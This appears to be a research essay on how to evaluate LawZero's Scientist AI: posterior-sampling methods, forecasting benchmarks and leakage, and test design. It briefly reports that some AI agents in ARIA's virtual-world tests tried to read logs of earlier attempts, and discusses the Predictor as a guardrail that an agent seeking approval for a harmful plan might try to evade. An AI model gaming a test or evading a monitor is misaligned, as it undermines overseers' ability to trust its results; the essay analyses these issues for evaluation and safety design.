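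The next test used real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. Biologists had already proposed a graph with 17 arrows for these proteins, though it may be incomplete or partly wrong. Deleu and colleagues measured how often each method gave a higher probability to an arrow in the biologists' graph than to one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. With 853 observations of undisturbed cells, no method did much better than guessing. The GFlowNet scored 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548.

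Experiments that disturbed the cells made the problem easier. On 5,400 observations that included such experiments, the exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a Markov chain method 0.665. The GFlowNet therefore achieved about 63% of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing, compared with 52% for the Markov chain method. It still fell well short of the exact posterior, even though the problem had only 11 variables.

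The same data show that a popular measure can favour graphs that omit most of the arrows in the biologists' graph. It counts how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the biologists' version. A method called BCD Nets had the best average on the undisturbed cells, at 18.1 changes, compared with 22.9 for the GFlowNet. But the 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two distinct graphs, with about four arrows each. A graph with no arrows would have needed 17 changes, fewer than the average for any method in the comparison.

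For simulated graphs with 20 and 50 variables, Deleu and colleagues had no exact posterior, so they compared their samples with the graph that had generated the data. The method was competitive at both sizes, but its results varied more at 50, partly because the network had not fitted the data well. Matching the true graph is weaker evidence than matching the posterior. With only 100 data points, the correct posterior may be spread over many graphs, and a method that confidently picks the true one may have done so by chance.

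More data made training harder. If an arrow makes every record 1% more probable, it multiplies a graph's weight by 2.7 when there are 100 records, but by about 2 × 10²³ when there are 5,400. The network has to learn these enormous differences in weight between neighbouring graphs. Flattening the weights would make this easier, but the network would then sample from a different distribution. Some graphs, such as A → B and B → A, also imply exactly the same pattern of dependence among the variables, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. A large dataset can thus leave a few equally good explanations separated by graphs with almost no probability, which is about the worst case for a sampler. This matters for a system meant to learn from most of what people have written.

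Later work built on this method. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) used one network to sample both the graph and the strength of each causal link. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) trained a helper to look for explanations that the main network was missing. The three algorithms it compared did about equally well on graphs with five to eight variables, so the graphs on which we can check the answers may be too easy to show which method misses the fewest explanations.

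### Averaging without writing the theories down

Prior-fitted networks are also a form of amortized inference, but they make predictions without first inferring a causal graph. A developer writes a program that generates random causal processes, uses each one to fill in a table of data, and hides one entry. The network learns to predict the hidden entry from the rest of the table. After training on millions of these synthetic tables, it can make predictions for a real table in a single pass.

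The network is trained on the log score, and the best possible score comes from averaging the predictions of all the processes that could have produced the table, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose that proteins A and B rise and fall together in many of the made-up tables, and that lowering A lowers B in half of those. A network that always gave a probability of 0.99 that lowering A lowers B would score badly, so training pushes its answer toward 0.5 without requiring it to state either theory of how the proteins are related.

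The best-known example is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the largest tables each version handles. These limits are soft. The last column shows the number of rows times the number of columns.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| TabPFNv2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 5 million |
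| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 | 100 million |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 million |

The newest version can also handle more columns when a table has fewer rows, up to 20,000 columns with 1,000 rows. According to its technical report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), networks of this general kind have replaced gradient-boosted trees, the default method for decades, as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized tables. This is probably the best evidence that a network trained to approximate a posterior can overtake an established competitor.

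TabPFN is still a long way from a Scientist AI. Its developers wrote its prior for tables, and the prior doesn't capture everything about real ones, since Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports even better performance after fine-tuning on real data. The number of cells in a table also measures how much evidence the model can handle rather than how many explanations. A million rows may leave only one plausible explanation, while fifty rows may leave thousands.

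Until recently, there was little evidence on how closely these networks match the posterior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested this on classification problems where a small neural network with random weights generated the labels. As a reference, they ran 24 long Markov chains on each problem. Predictions from the chains were slightly better, with the largest gap for table sizes that had been rare in training.

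The last result matters for guardrails because the most dangerous actions may be unlike anything in the training data. LawZero's design reserves a share of training for questions about harm, which should help, but only with the kinds of harm that someone thought to include.

Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks with the same settings but different random starting points and different synthetic data. The networks disagreed somewhat, and making them larger did not eliminate the disagreement. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks improved the results. The researchers prove that the networks' average error equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a part that averaging removes. Only the part that averaging removes shows up as disagreement.

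In the drug example, the right answer is 0.5. If one network outputs 0.99 and another outputs 0.01, each is off by 1.61 in expected log score, but their average is exactly right and their disagreement is a warning. If both output 0.99, the individual errors are the same size, but averaging doesn't reduce them and there is no disagreement to reveal them. LawZero could train several Predictors and treat disagreement as a reason for caution, but agreement would not prove that no explanation is missing.

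Researchers are now applying the same approach to causal questions, and most reduce the number of graphs that a network has to consider. *DAG-FM* (2026) trains one network to approximate the posterior over graphs for many kinds of causal process. *DCD-PFN* (2026) starts by finding each variable's closest relatives in the graph, which takes a much smaller search than finding the whole graph. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) groups causes into shared factors, which shrinks the search but makes the result approximate. Other systems, such as Do-PFN and CausalPFN, predict the effect of an intervention directly, without outputting a graph. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a mismatch between the synthetic processes used in training and the real one can bias the estimated effects.

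*Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) takes a more conservative approach. It uses the network only to score graphs and leaves the search to an older method, so it keeps that method's mathematical guarantees. The paper also notes that the theoretical properties of fully amortized methods are still poorly understood. The Scientist AI would be fully amortized and would answer far broader questions than any of these methods.

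### From causal theories to a handful of sentences

LawZero's design has changed, and graph size is now less relevant to it. In the 2025 proposal, the theory generator resembled a giant version of Deleu and colleagues' sampler, and the component that answers questions would have learned partly from data simulated with the generator's theories. Bengio and colleagues argued that this would take less real data, because it is often easier to state how something works than to work out the consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers had tried such methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier ones to handle, and that nobody had shown how to scale the methods up.

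The 2026 design still uses full causal models to define the posterior, but no component has to write one out. The Explainer only has to propose a few latent statements, sometimes linked in a chain or a small graph. This avoids the step that nobody knew how to scale, but it makes it harder to tell what has been left out.

The change makes a missed explanation less damaging, because the Predictor considers both the case where a statement is true and the case where it is false. Suppose the Explainer proposes "A causes B" but not "B causes A". The Predictor must still estimate what happens if A doesn't cause B. If it assigns "A causes B" a probability of 0.5, and assigns a probability of 0.01 to the drug lowering B when that statement is false, the average probability that the drug lowers B is still 0.5. A sampler of whole theories that had found only "A causes B" would not include the case where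 A doesn't cause B.

The protection fails if the Predictor overrates the only explanation it is given. For example, if it gives "A causes B" a probability of 0.9, the average rises to 0.89. A perfectly coherent Predictor would give the same final answer whatever statements the Explainer chose, so the Explainer is useful only because some questions are easier than others for real networks. A good Explainer breaks a hard question into several easier ones, but badly chosen statements may direct attention to the wrong theory.

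The closest existing work with language models treats a chain of thought as a latent variable between the question and the answer. Bengio and colleagues cite Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective to sample different lines of reasoning roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The Explainer would have to do something similar, but the Predictor would also assign a probability to each statement in the reasoning, which would show where an argument was weak.

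The number of variables is now a poor measure of progress. Deleu and colleagues' program received a list of 11 proteins, while the Explainer has to choose what to consider from everything one can say in a sentence. Ten well-chosen statements have only 1,024 combinations of true and false, which a computer could check one by one. Choosing the ten is the hard part, and a result on a 1,000-variable graph with a fixed list of variables would be little evidence that a system can do it.

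The size of the causal graph still matters when harm requires several events to occur together. Suppose an agent's plan is harmful only if all five of its steps succeed, and each has a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the risk is about 3%. If they all depend entirely on whether the agent has an administrator's password, they succeed or fail together and the risk is 50%. To distinguish these cases, the system has to consider the password and all five steps at once. A guardrail that can handle only three linked statements at a time could badly underestimate the risk of such a plan.

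### Agreement with known posteriors

Artificial problems allow the most direct check, because the testers can compute the right answer. They could describe made-up proteins and experiments in ordinary language, state how likely each kind of causal link is beforehand, and ask the Predictor for the probabilities of individual links and of the outcomes of new experiments. An exact algorithm would compute the correct posterior probabilities for problems with 5, 10, 15 and 20 variables. The testers could then measure how the gap between the Predictor's answers and the correct probabilities changes as problems get larger. An average gap of three percentage points at every size would be much more encouraging than one that grows from one point to fifteen.

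The questions should cover combinations of links, because a system can give the correct probability for every individual link and still give the wrong probabilities for whole explanations. Suppose the data leave two equally probable explanations, one in which A and B both cause C and one in which neither does. A system that assumes exactly one of them causes C, with equal probability, would give each link the correct probability of 0.5, but it would give "both cause C" a probability of 0 instead of 0.5.

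Testers can go beyond twenty variables if they choose the problems carefully. Ten groups of five variables, with no links between groups, have about 4.6 × 10⁴⁴ possible graphs. But each group's posterior is independent of the others, so the testers only need to score 29,281 graphs for each group. The system could use the same shortcut, so this would mostly test whether a longer problem causes errors, rather than whether the system can search a larger space.

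A frontier system that can write and run code could solve all these problems exactly. Success would therefore show that LawZero's training objective works as intended, but not whether the Predictor is competitive. Failure would be much more informative. Suppose the Predictor has a 95% chance of keeping the average gap below three points on problems with up to twenty variables if the design will become competitive, and a 70% chance if it will not. Success would then raise a 20% estimate that the design will become competitive to only 25%, while failure would lower it to 4%. A small model trained from scratch could take this test almost as soon as it existed, and the testing would cost very little.

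### Explanations found, and what each sample adds

Real problems have no exact posterior, but some have a documented list of rival explanations. The testers could collect 200 cases, such as failed experiments, disease outbreaks and industrial accidents, in which investigators seriously considered several causes. All the cases would date from after the training data ended. Experts would give each explanation a probability before seeing any system's output. Of the explanations that experts considered at least 5% likely, the score is the share that the Explainer proposes.

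The test has to allow enough tries to be fair. In 20 tries, even a perfect sampler has about a 36% chance of missing an explanation whose probability is 5%, but in 60 tries that chance falls to less than 5%. The testers should also limit each try to, say, five statements, because otherwise a system could find every explanation by listing all the possible statements.

The Explainer should be compared with a frontier model that gets the same 60 tries and is told to look for different explanations each time. This is a demanding standard because frontier models have been trained on many accident reports and differential diagnoses. To pass, the Explainer should find at least 80% of the listed explanations and at least as many as the frontier model.

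A high score would still not show that the Explainer improves the Predictor's answers, but the testers can check this by plotting accuracy against the number of samples. The table shows the average squared error of three samplers in the drug example, where the right answer is 0.5. Each sampler draws one theory at a time and averages the predictions.

| Samples averaged | Draws both theories equally often | Draws the second theory 10% of the time | Never draws the second theory |
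|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.240 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.159 | 0.240 |
| 64 | 0.004 | 0.155 | 0.240 |

With one sample, the three samplers are equally inaccurate. With 16, the first is close to the right answer, the second has almost stopped improving, and the third hasn't improved. For real questions, the testers can track the Brier score, since they can't measure the distance from the right probability. If the samples keep adding new information, the score should fall as the first sampler's error does.

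Ordinary language models also improve when they sample several chains of thought and combine the answers. To beat this, going from one Explainer sample to 16 should improve the Predictor's Brier score by more than going from one chain of thought to an average of 16 improves the score of a language model with the same size and training data. The Predictor's score after 16 samples should also be at least as good as the language model's, because a Predictor that starts out worse has more room to improve. This comparison doesn't cover whether the improvement justifies the extra compute.

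Passing both tests would be better evidence than any result on a larger graph. Suppose a design that will become competitive has a 60% chance of passing, and one that will not has a 20% chance. A pass would then raise a 20% estimate that the design will become competitive to 43%, and a failure would lower it to 11%. The evidence would be strongest for scientific questions, where a researcher can check a proposed explanation by experiment. A guardrail has a harder task, because an agent trying to get its plan approved will look for the harmful explanation that the Explainer never proposes.

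## Predicting events and experimental results before they are known

A system that overlooks an explanation will eventually make a bad prediction. If the Predictor assigns a probability close to 1 that lowering protein A will lower protein B, and a laboratory lowers A and B does not change, we can see the mistake without computing a posterior or asking experts to list the possible theories.

Testers in the earlier tests had to write private questions, withhold whole fields or stop the training text at 1980 to keep the answers out of the training data. Predictions also avoid this problem, because the answers don't exist yet. No training text contains next month's inflation figure, and no search engine can return it.

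Forecasts of future events can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so many researchers back-test instead. They choose a past date, limit the system to what people knew then, and ask it about later events whose outcomes are already on record. A back-test gives a score the same day, but information about the outcomes can leak to the system.

### How the future leaks into a back-test

The choice of questions can give the answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system back-tested on this question in 2025 can work out the answer if it knows the current year. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have settled the question by 2025. At least 3.8% of one published question set had resolved early in this way, and at least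 10% of another was trivial for a similar reason. Questions that a program writes from old news articles can also give away their answers. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened.

Search tools can also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date, because web pages change without their dates changing and rankings reflect current interests. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until 2021.

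A model's training data may also extend past its published cutoff. Companies publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, and it then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping from that month. They add that the model might have guessed the date from earlier news.

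Even a faint memory of an outcome can inflate a model's forecasting score. Suppose that, without leaked text, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that later happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that moving halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the squared error for any starting forecast.

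Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. It compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. They scored five flagship models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of them still did better on the older questions, which an auditor would have read as a sign of leakage. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leaked answers. An auditor needs outside information, such as the exact cutoff or a second model whose training ended earlier. If the exact cutoff is known, the auditor can look for the sudden jump in error that leakage would cause there.

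LawZero could provide both more easily than most developers, because it plans to train models from scratch on dated records. Its back-tests could therefore be cleaner than those of commercial models, as long as the contextualization software doesn't introduce later knowledge through its labels. Back-tests would be useful during development, but a signpost that has to persuade sceptics should use live questions, even though that means waiting for the answers.

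### How well models forecast world events

ForecastBench is a live test with two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from templates and published time series, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. All entrants answer before the outcome exists. On the main leaderboard, they may use search, fine-tuning or several models at once.

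The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers last collected forecasts from them and from the general public in 2024. The table gives Brier scores for that round and for two AI systems that *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) back-tested on the same questions. They are OpenAI's o3 and the paper's own system, which the investment firm Bridgewater built from several language-model agents.

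| Forecaster | All 498 questions | 76 market questions |
|---|---|---|
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1035 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1096 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.0740 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 |
| Market price | – | 0.0965 |

Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, which makes a lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters hard to trust.

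In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported live results in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system came from the startup Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The public had fallen behind AI systems earlier, with its median member in 22nd place by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

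ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* quotes a leaderboard on which the superforecasters scored 69.3 and the company's own Foresight-v3, in fourth place, scored 67.7. That gap is roughly 0.01 in Brier score.

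The human baseline in this comparison is shaky. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' answers date from a single engagement in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. In spring 2026 it put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039, which corresponds to an index of about 80. By August their index was 75.6, according to *The copier line*. Their forecasts hadn't changed, so the drop must have come from newly resolved questions or from the difficulty adjustment. The August figure is based on only 57 resolved market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a much better comparison.

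In a more direct contest in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, but Metaculus's 95% interval runs from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the previous contest, in 2025, the humans had won by 20 points. Still, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in 2026.

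On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

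The cup doesn't prove that AIs forecast better than the best people, who may not have entered. Its scoring also rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth the longest, which favours entrants that can update around the clock. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing startups, likened the results of such tournaments to exhibition matches. But the win does show that the Predictor would face strong competition from whatever a capable hobbyist can build around a commercial model.

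### What search and scaffolding contribute

Unlike such bots, a bare Predictor wouldn't read the news. Some earlier studies found that search didn't improve language models' forecasts. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude search methods and partly to prompts that already included market prices, which reflect much of the news. On the market questions, their system scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 when the model could choose its own searches and follow up on the results.

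*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how a bare Predictor might do. It back-tested eight recent models on 287 questions dated July 1, 2026, a date after all eight had finished pretraining. Each model answered once from memory and once with access to an archive of older pages and to web pages that another model had screened for later information. The table shows four of the results, converted to Brier scores.

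| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

GPT-6 Astra improves on the constant answer by only 0.041 from memory, but by 0.077 with search. About four-fifths of the gain came from the archive alone, which contains nothing captured after July 1, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of it. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six models with search did about as well as the market, while all eight did worse than the market from memory.

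Wang, Wang and Deng also tested two models that their developers had trained specifically to return calibrated probabilities. Neither used search, and both scored close to the constant answer. This training evidently didn't make up for the missing news, though at least one model was fairly small, with 27 billion weights.

Scaffolding here means the code that runs searches, queries a model several times and combines the answers. In a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, the best scaffolded bots beat plain ones by 5 to 11 points per question. The plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress. Part of the benefit comes from correcting forecasts that are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that language models often answer something like 60% when 85% would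 be right.

A fair test can give the Predictor most of these advantages. Its answers depend on the context it is given, so testers can give both systems the same packet of dated documents for each question, then average and recalibrate both sets of answers in the same way. This measures how well each system uses evidence, but not how well it finds evidence. Testers should also ask each question without the packet to see how well each system answers from its training alone.

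### Predicting what an experiment will show

Predicting experimental results is a more direct test of what the Scientist AI is meant to do than predicting elections or oil prices, because an experimenter changes something and observes the effect. Knowing that proteins A and B rise and fall together isn't enough to predict how a drug that lowers A will affect B.

An early study suggested that language models were good at predicting experimental results. For BrainBench, Luo and colleagues (2024) paired abstracts of real neuroscience papers with versions that reported a different but plausible result. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The models had no search tools and chose the version to which they assigned a higher probability as text. But recognising a real result beside a fake one is easier than predicting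 it. The rest of the abstract may also contain hints, since the researchers wrote it after they knew the result.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have memorised. But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes were right, because doubling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

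In machine learning, training on past results seems to help a great deal in predicting new ones. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether systems could tell which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on earlier comparisons and connected to a paper-search tool was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. On ideas about language processing, the fine-tuned system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts.

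In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models that predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's activity. None beat deliberately simple methods, such as adding up the effects of the individual genes. Beating a frontier model on such experiments may therefore be a weak test of a Predictor, because both could do worse than these simple methods.

Forecasting what scientists will do next is a different task. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) covers about 100,000 AI papers published between October 2023 and October 2025, with the first year available to the models and the second reserved for testing. In one of its four tasks, a model receives a paper's authors and key references and must write the title and abstract. GPT-5 averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real contribution. This score depends on both the choice of topic and the result, so a model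 could score poorly because it predicted the wrong topic, even if it would have correctly predicted the outcome of the actual experiment.

The British research agency ARIA built five virtual worlds to test whether AI systems can discover rules that no textbook contains (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). Each world has physics, chemistry or genetics that differ from ours, with about five hidden rules. An AI agent could use simulated instruments for up to 24 hours before it submitted a theory. In its best of three runs, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring ignored wrong rules, so guessing carried no penalty. Some agents in early runs tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated later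 runs.

With a small change, these worlds could be used to test the Predictor. The testers could show it a record of past experiments in a virtual world, describe a new experiment and ask for the probability of each outcome. The simulator would then produce the actual outcome within seconds. Since the rules are invented, the Predictor would have to infer them from the record. A high score would show that it learns causes from evidence, though only in a virtual world with five rules.

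### CASP as a model of a fair test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has run blind prediction tests every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes the laboratories will soon measure, or have just measured but not yet published. Teams have a few weeks to predict the shapes from the sequences. Independent assessors compare each prediction with the measured structure, without knowing which team made it.

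In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on CASP's main measure, where around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Biologists took the result seriously partly because DeepMind had no control over the proteins, the deadline or the scoring.

CASP also keeps the wait short, because the laboratory work is often finished or nearly finished when the teams start, but outsiders can't look up the result. The same approach would work for other experiments if laboratories agreed to deposit their results with a third party before publishing them. A researcher may still have mentioned a finding in a talk or a grant application, so the testers should search for such mentions and drop any question whose answer they can find.

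### How many questions it takes

Most of these comparisons are too small to detect a realistic difference between two good forecasters. Suppose the Predictor gives a 70% chance to a result that a frontier model gives 60%, and the result occurs. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, a difference of 0.07 in the Predictor's favour. On other questions the frontier model will do better. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions needed to detect an average difference of 0.01 is

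n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.01)² = 7.84 × 225 ≈ 1,760

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the difference to 0.005 would quadruple the required number to about 7,100. Under the same assumptions, the formula also gives the smallest difference that tests of other sizes could reliably detect.

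| Questions | Example of a test with that many | Smallest detectable Brier difference |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Superforecasters' resolved market questions | 0.056 |
| 99 | Metaculus professionals against bots | 0.042 |
| 287 | Wang, Wang and Deng's back-test | 0.025 |
| 498 | ForecastBench's 2024 round | 0.019 |
| 1,760 | | 0.010 |

A test with 99 questions would miss a real difference of 0.01 about nine times out of ten. "Statistically indistinguishable" therefore doesn't mean "equally good", as Metaculus points out about its 2026 result. Even if the Predictor and a frontier model were equally good, testers would need about 1,760 questions to show that the Predictor is at most 0.01 worse.

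The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but a forecaster's errors on results from the same study tend to be correlated. If the testers ask four questions about each study, and the score differences within a study have a correlation of 0.2, each question counts as only 1/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.625 of an independent one. They could then use 700 studies with 2,800 questions, which count as about 1,750 independent ones.

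Related questions also let a forecaster gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system answering many questions about American politics before an election with even odds. If it picks a winner and bases all its answers on that guess, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score, while an honest forecaster gets a middling one. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy on average, but it doesn't prevent this gamble when only first place counts. Spreading the questions over 700 unrelated studies makes such a gamble much less likely to succeed.

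### What should count as a win

Before any results come in, LawZero should register one version of the Predictor, the method for querying it and the exact analysis. If LawZero entered ten versions and reported the best, luck alone could produce a win. Consequence-invariance also rules out keeping whichever version's forecasts came true. An independent organisation should keep all the forecasts secret until the results arrive, so that the forecasts can't influence the experimenters.

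The opponent should be the frontier model that does best on a separate set of practice questions, and it should receive the same packet of documents as the Predictor. The Predictor wins if its average Brier score on the 2,800 questions is lower than the opponent's and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

The Predictor should also beat people who work in the field. Asking five experts about one question from each of the 700 studies would take 3,500 forecasts, or about 580 hours at ten minutes each. With 700 questions, the testers could detect a difference of about 0.016 between the Predictor and the experts' median forecast. They should also compare the Predictor with a simple rule, such as always giving the share of similar past experiments that found an effect. Journals prefer positive results, so the studies should come from registers or laboratory schedules, which list studies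 regardless of their results.

### Whether a win would mean a better world model

A system can win because it has better data on the subject. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 after learning from a public archive of measured protein structures and from related sequences across many species. That training didn't make it any better at forecasting chemical reactions or elections. Some bots in the Metaculus Cup also have private data. The British startup Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled datasets.

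The testers can check for this by fine-tuning the frontier model on the Predictor's domain data and repeating the comparison. If the Predictor's lead disappears, it came from that data. They should also report each field separately and include at least one for which LawZero collected no special data. A lead of 0.01 that comes entirely from pharmacology would make the Predictor a useful pharmacology tool, but a similar lead in materials science, psychology and machine learning would be much harder to explain without some general advantage.

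An ordinary model can also win because of the procedure it runs in. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a forecaster that runs an ordinary model inside a Bayesian procedure. On 400 back-tested ForecastBench questions, it outscored leading methods from the benchmark. A win by a system that reasons in a Bayesian way therefore isn't necessarily evidence for training a network toward a posterior. To credit LawZero's objective, testers would have to compare the Predictor with an ordinary model of the same size and training data, running both in the same procedure.

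Good forecasting may also come from knowing what usually happens, but people choosing a policy need to know what it would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that AI forecasters haven't yet proved themselves on such questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which concern how one event would change the chances of another.

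Testers could check whether a system relies on what usually happens by pairing studies whose descriptions are almost identical but whose causal structure differs. One study might lower protein A in normal cells, and the other might lower it in cells that lack the receptor through which A is thought to act. Such a system would give nearly the same probability of a given result in both studies. A system with the right causal model should give different probabilities, and would have the largest advantage when the two results differ.

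A Predictor that forecasts less accurately than a frontier model may still contain information that the model lacks. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better), yet a combination of the two beat the market alone. The testers should therefore check whether adding the Predictor's forecasts improves those of the frontier model. For a guardrail, this may matter more than which system is more accurate, since Wiblin's case for a weaker monitor depended on the monitor making different mistakes.

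How much a win should raise our estimate that the design will become competitive depends on how LawZero achieved it. My rough guess is that a Predictor trained from scratch would have a 40% chance of winning across several fields if the design will become competitive, and a 5% chance if it will not. A win would then raise an estimate of 20% to 67%, while a loss would lower it only to 14%, because beating the best frontier model is hard even for a design that will become competitive. For a fine-tuned model that wins in a single field, chances of 50% and 30% seem more realistic, and a win would raise the estimate only to 29%.

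### Experiments that finish soon

Waiting for the results of ordinary experiments could take longer than building the system. A clinical trial can run for several years, and a crop field study needs at least one growing season. If LawZero had a good Predictor in 2028 and tested it on new drug trials, most of the results would arrive in the 2030s.

Machine-learning experiments are much faster. A laboratory can train a small network in a few hours, so it could run hundreds of comparisons in a month, for example to test whether a change to the training data improves accuracy. The frontier model must not be able to run code during this part of the test, or it could run the experiment instead of predicting the result. These questions also favour frontier companies, whose models were probably trained on more text about machine learning than about most laboratory sciences.

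Online survey experiments take days, and researchers can write materials that no earlier study has used. Within a few weeks, automated laboratories can measure how hundreds of compounds affect cells or enzymes. Testers could also use results that laboratories have finished but not published, as in CASP, which would extend the test to slower subjects without adding to the wait. If machine learning, surveys, automated biology and unpublished results each supplied 175 studies, the testers could collect all 700 within about three months of registering the forecasts, provided the experimenters had prepared in advance.

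Choosing experiments that finish soon makes the sample less representative, because those experiments are cheap and easy to repeat. A Predictor might do well on them but badly on long-term toxicity, which matters more for a guardrail. LawZero can reduce this problem by also registering forecasts for several hundred trials already under way. This costs little, and some of those trials began years ago and will have results within months.

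## The cost of answering one question

A Predictor that forecasts better than any frontier model would still attract few users if each answer cost a hundred times as much. LawZero would pay for training compute once, but the cost of running the Predictor recurs with every question, or with every action an agent proposes when the Predictor is used as a guardrail.

The Predictor can answer directly in a single pass, or the system can average the Predictor's answers over several sets of the Explainer's latent statements. For each set, the system samples "true" or "false" for each statement using the Predictor's probabilities, and the Predictor then answers as if those values were known. Bengio and colleagues don't say how many sets an averaged answer needs or how much compute it would take.

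### Pricing an averaged answer

Most of the cost comes from writing and evaluating the statements:

cost = sets × statements per set × (cost of writing one statement + cost of one evaluation)

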